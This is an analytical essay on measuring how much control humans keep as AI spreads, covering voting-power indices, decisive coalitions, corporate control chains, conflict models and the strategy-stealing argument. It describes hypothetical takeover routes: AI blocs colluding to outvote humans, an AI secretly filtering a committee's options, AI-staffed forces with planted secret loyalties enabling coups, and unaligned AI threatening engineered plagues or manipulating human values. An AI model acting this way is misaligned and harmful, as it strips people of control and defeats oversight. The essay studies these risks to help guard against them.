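So far, this section has held the shares fixed and changed the rule for combining them, but in practice the shares affect each other. These effects can be good for people, as when the state regulates companies or public opinion restrains the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can also be bad. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Many governments later taxed and restricted cigarettes, so political power can also limit economic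 power. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that nothing in the links between the shares guarantees that it will.

An average of people's shares of control over the economy and politics does not show which one influences the other, so two societies with the same average can be heading for different levels of human control. Suppose people direct 60% of the economy and 90% of politics, for a mean of 75%. If money shapes politics but not the reverse, and the political share loses a fifth of the gap between the two each year, it falls to 84% after one year and about 70% after five, and the mean falls towards 60%. If instead laws shape the economy, and the economic share closes a fifth of the gap each year, it rises to 66% after one year and about 80% after five, and the mean rises towards 90%.

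Kulveit and colleagues expect the outcome to be worse than either simple case, because companies, governments and individuals each have reasons to hand more control to AI. Companies want profits, states want an advantage over other states, and some people want fewer obstacles to relationships with AI companions. All the shares could fall at once, even if a fall in one didn't cause the others to fall.

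Using a healthy domain to repair a damaged one may also backfire, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. A state gains leverage over people when it replaces their lost wages with payments, and it would also gain power over what they can say and read if it regulated AI-made culture to protect them. Giving voters more direct control of the state would reduce that danger but leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

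In the numbers above, suppose state payments raise people's economic share from 60% to 80% while their political share stays at 90%. The mean rises from 0.75 to 0.85. But people's economic share now depends on their political share, so a later political loss could reduce both. Before the payments, the two sources of influence were partly independent. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track interactions as well as separate shares, including AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where one kind of power turns into another.

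Sahoo argues that the loss of control starts with culture, because culture shapes what people want from the economy and the state. People usually notice when they cannot find work, but they may not feel that they have lost anything when their values change gradually. If this is right, a measure limited to economic, military and political control would record the loss late. The order is still uncertain, since a change in jobs can just as easily alter a culture.

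### What a total for humanity hides

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson describes how economic change could damage politics without AI systems controlling anything. He distinguishes "networkers", who process information and so could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to be physically present. In the 19th century, motors replaced muscle, while electricity carried information quickly over long distances and so made human thinking more useful. Large organisations came to need many educated people to run them, and Myerson suggests that the resulting growth of the middle class may have helped democracy spread.

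AI could reverse that by doing the networkers' work. Large companies and government departments would become cheaper to run, and larger organisations directed by fewer people could dominate the world. Myerson fears that such concentrated power would undermine vital political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations, but presents all this as informed speculation. The middle class is also only a possible contributing cause of democracy, so its loss would not necessarily undo democracy.

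Even so, the human share of the economy would not show the change Myerson describes. Suppose a company's 20 directors replace 5,000 office workers with AI agents that follow the directors' instructions. If the agents' work counts as human-directed because of those instructions, the human share is 100% both before and after the replacement.

A second figure can reveal the concentration. If *p* is the fraction of human-directed resources that one person directs, the effective number of holders is

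1 / (sum of *p*² over everyone)

When 1,000 people direct equal amounts, the effective number is 1,000. When one of them directs 99% and the others split the rest, the effective number is about 1.02, although the human share is 1 in both cases.

Concentration within each domain matters, but so does whether the same people are powerful in all of them. Imagine two countries of 1,000 people. In both, ten people direct 90% of the economy, ten direct 90% of the military and ten direct 90% of politics, and in each domain the other 990 people share the rest equally. Each domain has about 12 effective holders in both countries, so separate figures for the three domains would be identical. In one country the three groups are separate, so business owners, commanders and politicians have to bargain with one another. In the other they are the same ten people, who can do almost anything they agree on.

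AI might help a small group move from the first kind of country to the second. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even dictators have needed people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders or overthrow the government. A coup also depends on its participants keeping it secret. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with 20 participants stays secret 82% of the time, while one with 1,000 almost never does. Armed forces made up of AI systems would reduce the number of people a coup requires. A head of state could order such forces to ignore the courts, or a developer could give the systems a secret loyalty before an army bought them. A few people with sole access to the most capable AI might also use it to plan a coup and hack their opponents' defences.

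A successful coup of this kind would be some evidence that the AI systems were obedient, since they handed power to the people who gave the orders. But it could also make a later AI takeover easier, because the leaders would have to trust the systems with weapons and police, with far fewer humans watching them. Keeping enough skilled people to test the systems and shut them down would reduce that danger, but those people could also refuse to cooperate with the leaders.

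## How a share of resources becomes influence over decisions

How much a group can decide with its share of votes, stock or weapons depends on the rule that turns holdings into outcomes, which differs between parliaments, companies and wars. A party with 40% of the seats in a parliament may decide nothing if its opponents always vote together, while a shareholder with 40% of a company may decide nearly everything if thousands of small investors own the rest. So even a careful measurement of the human share of resources doesn't by itself show how much people can still decide.

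### Votes that never matter

Voting is the easiest case because the rule is explicit. A voter's power is how often their choice changes the result, an idea that Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace to a 1946 paper by L. S. Penrose. To calculate it, one lists every combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast, and counts those in which this voter would settle the result. With *n* voters there are 2^(*n* − 1) combinations, so

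ψ = (combinations in which the voter settles the result) / 2^(*n* − 1)

A voter who never makes a difference has a ψ of 0, and a dictator has a ψ of 1.

Two indices express voting power as a share of a total. The Banzhaf index divides each voter's ψ by the sum of all voters' ψ. The Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which, as voters join the yes side one at a time, a given voter is the one who gives it enough votes to win.

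The standard example comes from the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. Between 1958 and 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the European Commission, the EEC's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. The economist Leech points out that one might assume from these numbers that Luxembourg was over-represented, with a quarter as many votes as West Germany.

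Luxembourg's vote could never change the result on these proposals. It would have done so only if the other five countries had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. France could change the result whenever the others cast between 8 and 11 votes in favour. That happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations, so France's ψ was 10/32, or about 0.31.

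| Each of | Votes | Share of votes | ψ | Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy | 4 | 23.5% | 0.31 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 | 11.8% | 0.19 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Felsenthal and Machover put a price on these differences. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and you know nothing about how the members will vote. Buying one member's vote raises your expected payoff by ψ times £1 million, so France's vote would have been worth up to £312,500 to you and Luxembourg's nothing.

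Luxembourg's actual position was better than this. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains that when the Council voted without a Commission proposal, a decision needed the support of at least four countries as well as 12 votes. Luxembourg could then settle the result only when the three large countries were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against. Every country also had a veto until the end of 1965. In 1966, after a French boycott, Luxembourg's prime minister brokered a compromise that gave each country an informal veto over matters of vital national interest.

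Luxembourg could also have gained power by joining a bloc. Suppose it had agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands that all three would vote the way at least two of them wanted. The bloc would have had five votes, and any three of the four remaining players, counting the bloc as one, could have passed a proposal. Luxembourg's ψ would have risen from 0 to 0.19, while Belgium and the Netherlands would have kept the same power.

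### A council of humans and AI systems

Suppose a council needs 51 of its 100 votes to pass a proposal. Humans have 49 votes and vote as a bloc, one AI bloc has 26 votes, and another has 25. Any two of the three can pass a proposal, so each settles the result whenever the other two disagree. Each has a ψ of 1/2 and a third of total voting power on both indices, although humans have nearly twice as many votes as either AI bloc. If the AI blocs always vote together, they have 51 votes and humans have no voting power.

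| Human votes | AI votes | Human Banzhaf index if AI blocs vote independently | Human Banzhaf index if AI blocs vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 + 49 | 33% | 0% |
| 49 | 26 + 25 | 33% | 0% |
| 50 | 25 + 25 | 60% | 50% |
| 51 | 25 + 24 | 100% | 100% |

Humans can fall from 49 of 100 votes to 2 without losing any voting power if two AI blocs hold the rest and each still needs human votes to win when they disagree. But if humans fall from 51 votes to 49, they lose their majority, and with it at least two-thirds of their power and possibly all of it. A graph of the human share of votes would show a large decline in the first case and almost none in the second.

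At 49 votes, human power depends on how often the AI blocs agree. If they agree half the time, as they would by chance, humans settle half of all decisions. If they agree 90% of the time, humans settle 10%. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a reason to expect frequent agreement: a few companies and models will probably dominate AI agents, at least at first, so decisions that millions of people used to make may come from a few sources. Two copies of one model can still disagree if they serve different principals, as two lawyers from the same firm might. But they could make the same mistakes, and they would probably give similar answers to questions that neither principal has considered.

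Human unity matters just as much. The 51 human votes are worth 100% of the power only if every human votes the same way. If all the AI systems oppose a proposal, one human who joins them can block it, and if they all support one, two humans who join them can pass it. Human legislatures rarely agree so completely, so AI systems with 49% of the votes could probably win most close decisions by persuading a few people. (A later section considers whether a majority can guarantee that it keeps its share.)

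If humans hold 50 votes and the AI blocs cast the other 50 together, each side needs the other to pass anything, and the indices divide power equally. However, the power to block a proposal differs from the power to pass one, and the sociologist James Coleman measured the two separately, as Felsenthal and Machover explain. The power to prevent action is the probability that a voter could have blocked a proposal that passed, and the power to initiate action is the probability that the voter could have passed one that failed. Here humans have a power to prevent action of 1 but a power to initiate action of only 1/3, because human votes could not have passed a proposal that the AI blocs also voted against.

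A human veto lets people block new powers for AI systems, but does little to help them take back powers the systems already have. If AI systems already run a country's electricity grid, humans with 50 votes cannot remove them without AI support. The veto is more useful if people obtain it before AI systems gain such powers.

### What voting indices assume

The usual objection to these indices is that they treat all coalitions as equally likely, although real voters have allies and opinions. Under these indices, a Green member of parliament is as likely to vote with the coal lobby as with other Greens. The Shapley-Shubik index instead treats every size of coalition as equally likely, and every coalition of a given size as equally likely, which is no more realistic.

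Small departures from the assumption that voters are equally likely to vote yes or no can greatly change one voter's chance of settling the result. In a majority vote with 1,001 voters, each with a 50% chance of voting yes, that chance is about 1 in 40. If each instead has a 55% chance of voting yes, it falls to about 1 in 6,000, even though everyone still has one vote. Estimates of how much a citizen loses when an AI casts their vote would therefore depend heavily on which assumption is used.

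Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices measure only the power that comes from the voting rule. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. Someone designing a constitution cannot know who will be allied in thirty years, so it makes sense to ignore alliances at that stage. I think this is a good defence of the indices as a test of rules. It is much less useful for measuring how much influence people have now, because that depends partly on what AI systems want and how often they agree.

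People also disagree about what the indices measure. The Shapley-Shubik index estimates a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* mentions this interpretation and uses the index to study the Council under different voting thresholds. Penrose's measure concerns influence over whether a proposal passes, which affects winners and losers alike. Penrose's measure seems closer to what people fear losing to AI, since a law that lets AI systems command the police, for example, would affect everyone and would not give the winning side a prize to divide.

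Shares of power can also stay the same when everyone loses power. In a committee of three that decides by majority, each member has a ψ of 1/2. If the committee switches to unanimity, each member's ψ falls to 1/4, but each still has a third of the total. Nobody gains the lost influence, as with the amounts counted in *U*, and the members find it harder to change anything. A researcher following voting power over time should therefore report ψ as well as an index.

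Adding up the voting power of individual people does not give humanity's voting power either. Under the EEC's rule for Commission proposals, the ψ values of France, West Germany and Belgium add up to 0.81. If the three had formed a bloc, its ψ would have been 0.75. The individual values are calculated as if the three voted independently, so their sum does not measure the power they would have together.

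### The RAND model

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses some of the same ideas to measure how AI affects collective decisions in general. The model draws on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

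Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions, and the composition of minimal coalitions (who belongs to them). They also describe three ways people lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision rights and join decisive coalitions. In AI agenda control, AI systems affect which options reach the people who decide.

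The table applies the metrics to a hypothetical committee that starts with five humans and always decides by majority. The number of decisive coalitions serves as a simple summary of their distribution.

| Change | Decisive coalitions | Members in a minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions | Of these, all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two humans leave and nobody replaces them | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
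| AI systems replace two humans | 16 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| AI systems replace three humans | 16 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| An AI chooses the options | 16 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

No single metric detects all of these changes. When two humans leave, the minimal coalitions get smaller but remain entirely human, and each remaining member's ψ rises from 0.375 to 0.5. When AI systems replace humans, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their composition changes. With two AI members, every minimal coalition still includes at least one human, but three AI members can settle any decision by themselves.

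The last row shows no change at all, although agenda control can be very powerful. Suppose three people must decide whether their town will build a hospital, a school or a road:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | School | Road |
| Ben | School | Road | Hospital |
| Cleo | Road | Hospital | School |

When Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on whether to build a road, a hospital or a school, an AI that prepares the options can get any of the three results by leaving one option out. If it omits the road, Ana and Cleo vote for the hospital. If it omits the hospital, Ana and Ben vote for the school, and if it omits the school, Ben and Cleo vote for the road. The AI has no vote, and all three people vote for what they prefer, so the decision would look like an ordinary democratic one in the records.

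The AI's power here depends on Ana and Cleo disagreeing. If both wanted the hospital most, the AI could only stop them by leaving it off the list of options, which they would probably notice. Agenda control is more dangerous when people don't know which options are missing. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns of this in military planning. Systems that only advise on the use of force still narrow down the possible decisions before a human sees them, and their recommendations are hard to check under time pressure. Officials have paid little attention to these systems because a human makes the final decision.

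A researcher could include agenda control in the coalition metrics by treating the AI as a member with a veto over every proposal. In the committee of five, a minimal coalition would then be three humans and the AI. People could still block any proposal, but they could no longer pass one without the AI. The researcher would have to know that the AI is filtering the options, which is the hardest part to discover.

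#### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux's model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this state as a point of irreversibility and propose monitoring how far a society is from it. It resembles the dictatorship in a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences over three or more options can meet five conditions that all seem reasonable. One condition rules out dictators, and a common proof shrinks a decisive coalition until only one person is left. But the theorem is about which rules are possible, not whether real institutions will move towards dictatorship over time.

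The definition of the end state also includes some harmless arrangements. Twelve jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict have exactly one minimal coalition, which is all twelve of them, and it is decisive for every verdict they can give. Each juror can block a verdict, so this is almost the opposite of losing control to an AI. A single minimal coalition could also consist of generals rather than AI systems, so the end state is a warning about AI only when one also knows who belongs to the coalition.

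In another way, the definition is too strict. Suppose AI systems control the army, the banks and the courts, but residents still choose the colour of their town's park benches. By this definition, the society has not reached the end state, because the AI coalition is not decisive for all choices. Counting choices would be as misleading as counting trades, so monitoring would need to concentrate on choices that affect who controls other choices.

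The structure of coalitions does not by itself make a loss permanent. For example, a king who is decisive for all choices may still give up the throne. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux expects permanence because the AI systems might not agree to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems could be very costly. A later section considers these claims about behaviour and technology.

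#### Counting humans who do not decide

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. A rule might require every decisive coalition to include at least two humans. This would stop three AI members of a committee from outvoting everyone else. But two officials who approve whatever they receive would satisfy the rule, because the model counts the members of a coalition and doesn't measure whether they have thought about the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these officials would have formal authority but not real authority.

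This weakness matters in practice because governments already rely on human participation. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in recent American rules for AI in government, and questions whether it keeps officials accountable. One remedy would be to count a person as part of a decisive coalition only if they reject a reasonable fraction of bad proposals in tests.

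Moon and Boudreaux also want researchers to develop evaluations of how AI systems affect human decision-making, to complement existing evaluations of capabilities and safety. They recommend tracking who belongs to decisive coalitions over many years, since individual changes may not look catastrophic. They also say organisations should check whether they could restore human decision-making if needed, which means retaining people who know how to do the work.

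Boudreaux says in the interview that the team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit would have to examine institutions as well as the model. The same AI could draft letters in one housing office and decide who gets a home in another, and only the second office would have changed its decisive coalitions. Testing the AI before release couldn't show which use an office would choose.

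### Majority stakes and chains of companies

Companies turn ownership into control even more unevenly than councils do. Someone with 51% of the voting shares can usually choose the board, which leaves the owners of the other 49% with little say. Control can also pass through a chain of companies. Suppose an investor owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C. The investor controls all three but has a claim to only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, of C's profits. If an AI managed the investor's shares, other people could have a claim to the remaining 87% and still be unable to outvote it.

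In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) traced such chains around the world. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and followed their owners and subsidiaries in both directions, building a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders with a million ownership links. They assigned full control of a company to any owner with more than 50% of it, and none to the other owners. For each owner, they then added up the revenue of all the companies it controlled directly or through other companies.

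Control over these corporations' combined revenue was much more concentrated than the revenue itself. 737 owners, or 0.61% of the owners and companies in the ranking, held 80% of the control, whereas it took the top 4.35% to account for 80% of the revenue. A core of 147 corporations, three-quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40% of the control. They were part of a wider core whose members held about three-quarters of one another's shares.

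The 50% rule seems too strict for companies with many small shareholders. Suppose one fund owns 10% of a company and 90 other investors own 1% each. The fund has no control under the 50% rule and 10% if control equals ownership. Vitali and colleagues also tried a third rule, which squares each owner's stake and divides it by the sum of all the squares. This gives the fund 100 / (100 + 90), or 53% of control. Penrose's measure gives a ψ of about 0.7, because the small investors usually split fairly evenly and the fund can then decide the result. Vitali and colleagues found a similar overall concentration of control under all three of their rules.

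There is some evidence that voting indices can measure power in large companies with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study of such companies by Leech. The Banzhaf index matched experts' judgements of which large shareholders had real power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did.

The network shows who could exert control, but not who does. Some economists argue that financial institutions do not usually buy shares to run companies. Vitali and colleagues cite evidence that some do, but they found no study showing whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. If its members usually disagree, adding up their control exaggerates what they can do together, as with the two AI blocs. The measure also covers only control over other companies. Walmart ranked at the top for revenue but had no network control because it owned no shares in the other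 corporations, even though its managers directed an enormous business.

Companies that own one another make the human share hard to measure. Suppose two companies each own 60% of the other, and people own the remaining 40% of both. People are then the only ultimate owners, so the human share is 100% by legal title. But the two companies can vote their shares to keep each other's boards in place, whatever the human owners want. If AI systems ran both companies, people would control neither, despite being the only ultimate owners. Laws that stop companies from voting such shares would return control to the human shareholders.

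### Winning a conflict

In a conflict, nobody has agreed on a number of votes that settles the matter. Economists often use a contest success function instead, which turns each side's strength into a probability of winning. For two sides with strengths *x* and *y*, the first side's probability is

*p* = *x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures how much an advantage in strength matters. When *m* is 0, both sides have an even chance, whatever their strength. When *m* is 1, a side's probability of winning equals its share of total strength. As *m* gets very large, the stronger side almost always wins. A human side with 40% of the strength wins with probability 0.40 when *m* is 1, 0.31 when *m* is 2, and 0.16 when *m* is 4.

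| Human strength | AI strength | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 40 | 30 and 30, as rivals | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

In the last row, three sides all fight one another, and each side's chance of winning is its *x*^*m* divided by the sum of *x*^*m* for all three. The human side is now the strongest, so a higher *m* raises its chance. If the two AI forces joined, the human chance of winning when *m* is 4 would fall from 0.61 to 0.16, even if no one's weapons changed. When *m* is 1, joining would make no difference.

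The consequences of these probabilities depend on whether the sides fight many small disputes or one conflict over everything. If *m* is 2, a human side with 40% of the strength should win about 31 of a hundred separate disputes over small pieces of territory. In a single conflict over all the territory, the same side has a 31% chance of keeping everything and a 69% chance of losing it. The expected share is the same, but most people would care which situation they faced, especially if they could never recover from a defeat.

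The outcome also depends on how much each side commits, which may be less than what it owns. If people use all of their 40 units and AI systems use only half of their 60, people win with probability 0.64 when *m* is 2. The United States did not commit everything it had in Vietnam, which may be part of why its superior power did not decide the war.

*m* would be hard to estimate for a conflict between humans and AI systems. The capability ratio has the same form as the formula with *m* equal to 1. Its poor record in predicting disputes might mean that strength matters less than people think, or that the ratio measures strength badly, and a researcher who fitted *m* to the same data could not easily tell which. The value of *m* could also change with technology. If an AI could disable its opponent's weapons by finding a single flaw in their software, a small lead in hacking might decide the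 conflict even if the opponent had far more tanks.

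## Whether a majority can keep its share by copying its rivals

People can lose share without giving anything up if AI systems' resources grow faster than theirs. For example, an investor whose $50 doubles every year while a rival firm's $50 triples has 1.7% of their combined wealth after ten years.

In general, if people start with a share *s*₀ and multiply their holdings by *a* each year, and AI systems multiply theirs by *b*, people's share after *t* years is

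*s* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *s*₀) / *s*₀) × (*b* / *a*)^*t*)

For a given starting share, how the share changes depends only on the ratio *b* / *a*. The investor's share would have fallen just as quickly in a shrinking economy where the investor lost half their money every year and the rival lost a quarter of theirs.

The decline can look slow at first. If people start with 99% of the total and their holdings grow by a constant 3% a year while AI systems' holdings grow by a constant 30%, people still have 91% after ten years. They have 48% after twenty years and 8% after thirty.

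The formula doesn't explain why AI systems would grow faster. If people could do whatever the AI systems were doing to grow by 30%, they could grow by 30% too, and their share would stay at 99%. (Whether they could get the same result by owning the AI companies is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

### What a majority can guarantee

The researcher Jessica Taylor turned this idea into two theorems about symmetric unit-sum games. Each player chooses a move, and each player's share of a prize depends on everyone's moves. It may also depend on a fact that nobody knows, such as where the best land is. "Unit-sum" means that the shares always add up to 1. "Symmetric" means that the rules treat all players alike, so if two players swap moves, they also swap shares. Players can form coalitions that plan their moves together.

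By Taylor's second theorem, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. To do this, the coalition must know its rivals' policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their moves.

In the proof, the majority copies the minority's strategy. Suppose 90 of 100 players are human and 10 are AI systems. The humans split into nine teams of ten, and each team chooses its moves with the same probabilities as the AI team, independently of the other teams. All ten teams are then in the same position, so each has the same expected share of the prize. The AI team's expected share is therefore 10%, and the humans' combined share is 90%.

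With 60 humans and 40 AI systems, the humans can form only one team of 40. That team can expect to win as much as the AI team, so the AI team can't expect more than half. The 20 humans left over might win nothing, so 60% of the players can guarantee only 50% of the prize. For a coalition with a fraction *f* of the players, *k* is 1 / (1 − *f*), rounded down, so the guarantee rises in steps.

| Humans out of 100 players | Human teams as large as the AI team | Share humans can guarantee |
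|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | Almost none |
| 50 | 1 | 50% |
| 60 | 1 | 50% |
| 66 | 1 | 50% |
| 67 | 2 | 67% |
| 75 | 3 | 75% |
| 90 | 9 | 90% |

One commenter at first took the theorem to mean that a majority can always get at least its proportional share, but then found a counterexample. The commenter pointed out that the counterexample also shows that Taylor's bound can't be improved.

A simple version of the counterexample has five players, who each put in $1 and choose red or blue. Those who choose the less popular colour split the $5. Two players work together, one choosing red and the other blue. If the other three all choose blue, the one player on red takes all $5. The three do best by putting one player on red and two on blue. The two players on red, one from each side, then get $2.50 each. The three make up 60% of the players but can get at most half the money, even if they see the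 pair's choices before making their own.

The first row of the table follows from Taylor's first theorem, which shows that a majority can sometimes take nearly everything. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular number share the prize equally. If 51 players secretly agree on a random number, that number will always be the most popular. The other 49 can only guess, and their combined expected share is less than 0.1% of the prize. A longer list of numbers would bring that share arbitrarily close to zero.

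Minorities do well in some games, but this example shows that no strategy protects them in every game. As with votes, a fall in share from 50% to 49% can matter far more than a fall from 66% to 50%.

A more practical strength of the second theorem is that it does not require the majority to be better organised than its rivals, because each human team of ten only has to coordinate as well as the ten AI systems do. Large groups find it harder to keep secrets, so a small AI coalition might otherwise spy on humans more easily than humans could spy on it.

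However, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose nine humans and one AI each pick a number, and whoever is closest to a hidden target takes the whole prize. If the humans pick in the same way as the AI, together they have a 90% chance of getting everything and a 10% chance of getting nothing. If the prize were the future of civilisation, many people would consider that a terrible gamble, even though the humans' expected share is 90%.

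### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano applied Taylor's reasoning to a world in which unaligned AI systems control 1% of resources and people control 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each controlling as much as the AI systems do. If every group gained influence as effectively as the AI systems did, people would end up with 99% of the influence.

Whether a majority can keep its share by copying its rivals depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run, while an AI might already have a fixed goal.

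The assumption is most plausible for ordinary ways of getting rich. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI could make the same trades for its owner. Copying can also work for strategies that rely on allies. An AI might prefer to do business with others that share its goals, and people could do the same as long as their values were at least as common. A majority can therefore copy a minority's use of allies, though the reverse isn't always true.

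Other strategies are harder to copy. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules favour one set of values. Someone with different values couldn't use the same manoeuvre, though a large enough group might be able to set up a parliament with different rules.

Taylor also noticed that the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts, so a group that owns farmland can't simply imitate an AI that owns a copper mine. The group would have to copy how the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that from what the AI does.

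The total must also be roughly fixed, as in Taylor's games. Christiano argues that it is, because the resources available in the long run depend mostly on distant stars that nobody can affect yet. Expanding into space a few decades earlier would make little difference, since stars and galaxies change over much longer periods. The main exception is that people or AI systems could destroy civilisation, leaving nothing to divide.

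### Understanding a strategy and carrying it out

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Mark Xu's blog, separates two reasons why copying might fail. Xu, a researcher, works on alignment at the Alignment Research Center, according to a profile on a discussion forum. In the essay's example, a hedge fund with $1 million loses $100,000 of it to a competitor. The fund could split the remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds and have each one invest as the competitor does.

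The fund may be unable to copy the competitor because it doesn't understand what the competitor is doing, since investment firms hide their methods. It may also understand the method but be unable to carry it out. For example, if the competitor trains a machine learning model on old market data, a fund without good engineers can't do the same. Similarly, a person could know that the Go program AlphaGo searches through enormous numbers of possible moves, but no human could search through that many.

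A better description can make up for a lack of skill. A fund with the competitor's code and data could run the model without being able to design it. Skill can also make up for a poor description, because a very capable fund might need only the instruction to make as much money as possible. People can therefore keep up with AI systems either by studying how the systems reach their plans or by building aligned systems that are equally good at planning.

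Xu treats the first as a purpose of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. Copying the way an AI thinks could also help when copying its actions wouldn't work for people. For example, killing all humans might increase an AI's power, but people can't gain power that way. They might still be able to use the kind of reasoning that produced that plan to find plans that suit them.

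By the time a rival has used a plan, it may be too late to copy it. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources could win by a surprise attack, people would gain nothing by learning the technique afterwards. In Christiano's version, an aligned AI would search for good plans in the same way as an unaligned one, so people would not need to see a plan used first. The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy that an opponent could have used.

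That answers the objection about delay, but a surprise attack is still hard to match. The AI knows whom it wants to attack, while people may not know they have an enemy. To match it, people would have to find and disable every dangerous AI first, and they would need good evidence to avoid disabling harmless ones.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is a failure of alignment, in which developers can build very capable AI systems but can't make them pursue human aims. Building such a system would then be a very good strategy for an AI that shares its aims but a very bad one for people. Institutions could cause a weaker version of the same problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue easily measured goals, people with subtler goals will find it harder to build organisations that serve them. Christiano worries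 less about this because companies and bureaucracies still depend heavily on the people in them.

#### Fragile and persuadable humans

An AI that tries to do what people want needs living people to tell it what that is, so a rival AI with a fixed goal, which doesn't need this guidance, could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. AI systems have weaknesses too, such as their need for chip factories and electricity, and it is unclear which side would be more vulnerable. Christiano thinks that in an extreme case people could protect themselves by going into cold storage until the danger had passed, but that this would almost certainly be unnecessary.

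Changing what people want would reduce a majority's share of control as effectively as killing its members. People could avoid manipulation by cutting themselves off from nearly everyone, but few would accept that, and physically isolating themselves from a plague would probably be easier to bear than giving up conversation. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. One good slogan might persuade people to make the universe as complex as possible, but no slogan could convey everything they care about now. Those who hold the simpler value could then use persuasion in a way that others can't copy.

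Values also change between generations without AI. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had little chance of making later generations carry them out. Christiano calls this the most obvious way that strategy stealing has failed in history, but he is fairly relaxed about it because today's values are the product of many such changes and later generations may be wiser. This is less reassuring if AI systems or genetic engineering cause the change, because the new values could be much stranger.

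#### Threats and recklessness

A minority that cares less about survival can make threats that a majority can't. Suppose people hold 99 units and AI systems hold 1, and the AI systems threaten to destroy everything unless their total rises to 50. If people refuse, they keep their 99 units unless the threat is carried out, in which case they lose everything. If they give in, they keep 50, which is more than they would expect to keep by refusing if they think the chance of destruction is above 49.5%. If the AI systems demand a total of only 10 units, people do better to give in once that chance exceeds about 9%.

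People can't respond with the same threat if everyone knows they would never carry it out. They could try to build a reputation for refusing all such demands, but that would be risky against an opponent that might carry out its threat. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is and can imagine it being "a big deal".

A reckless AI could also gain an advantage without threatening anyone, by using a profitable technology that carries some risk of extinction while people held back. Christiano thinks this matters less, because someone trying to kill everyone is much more likely to succeed than someone who takes risks. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that some people might want to kill everyone, for example to end all suffering, and could build AI systems to do it. Christiano agreed that such people would have an advantage.

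#### Coordination

AI systems with simple, explicit goals might merge into one coalition by agreeing on a compromise between those goals. People would find it harder to write down what they want, so their 99 groups might waste effort competing with one another. Christiano thinks people could reasonably solve this by dividing the proceeds of joint projects fairly, voting on how to use them, or holding lotteries that give one group control of the resources. Dai was less confident that coordination would become easy, even in the long run.

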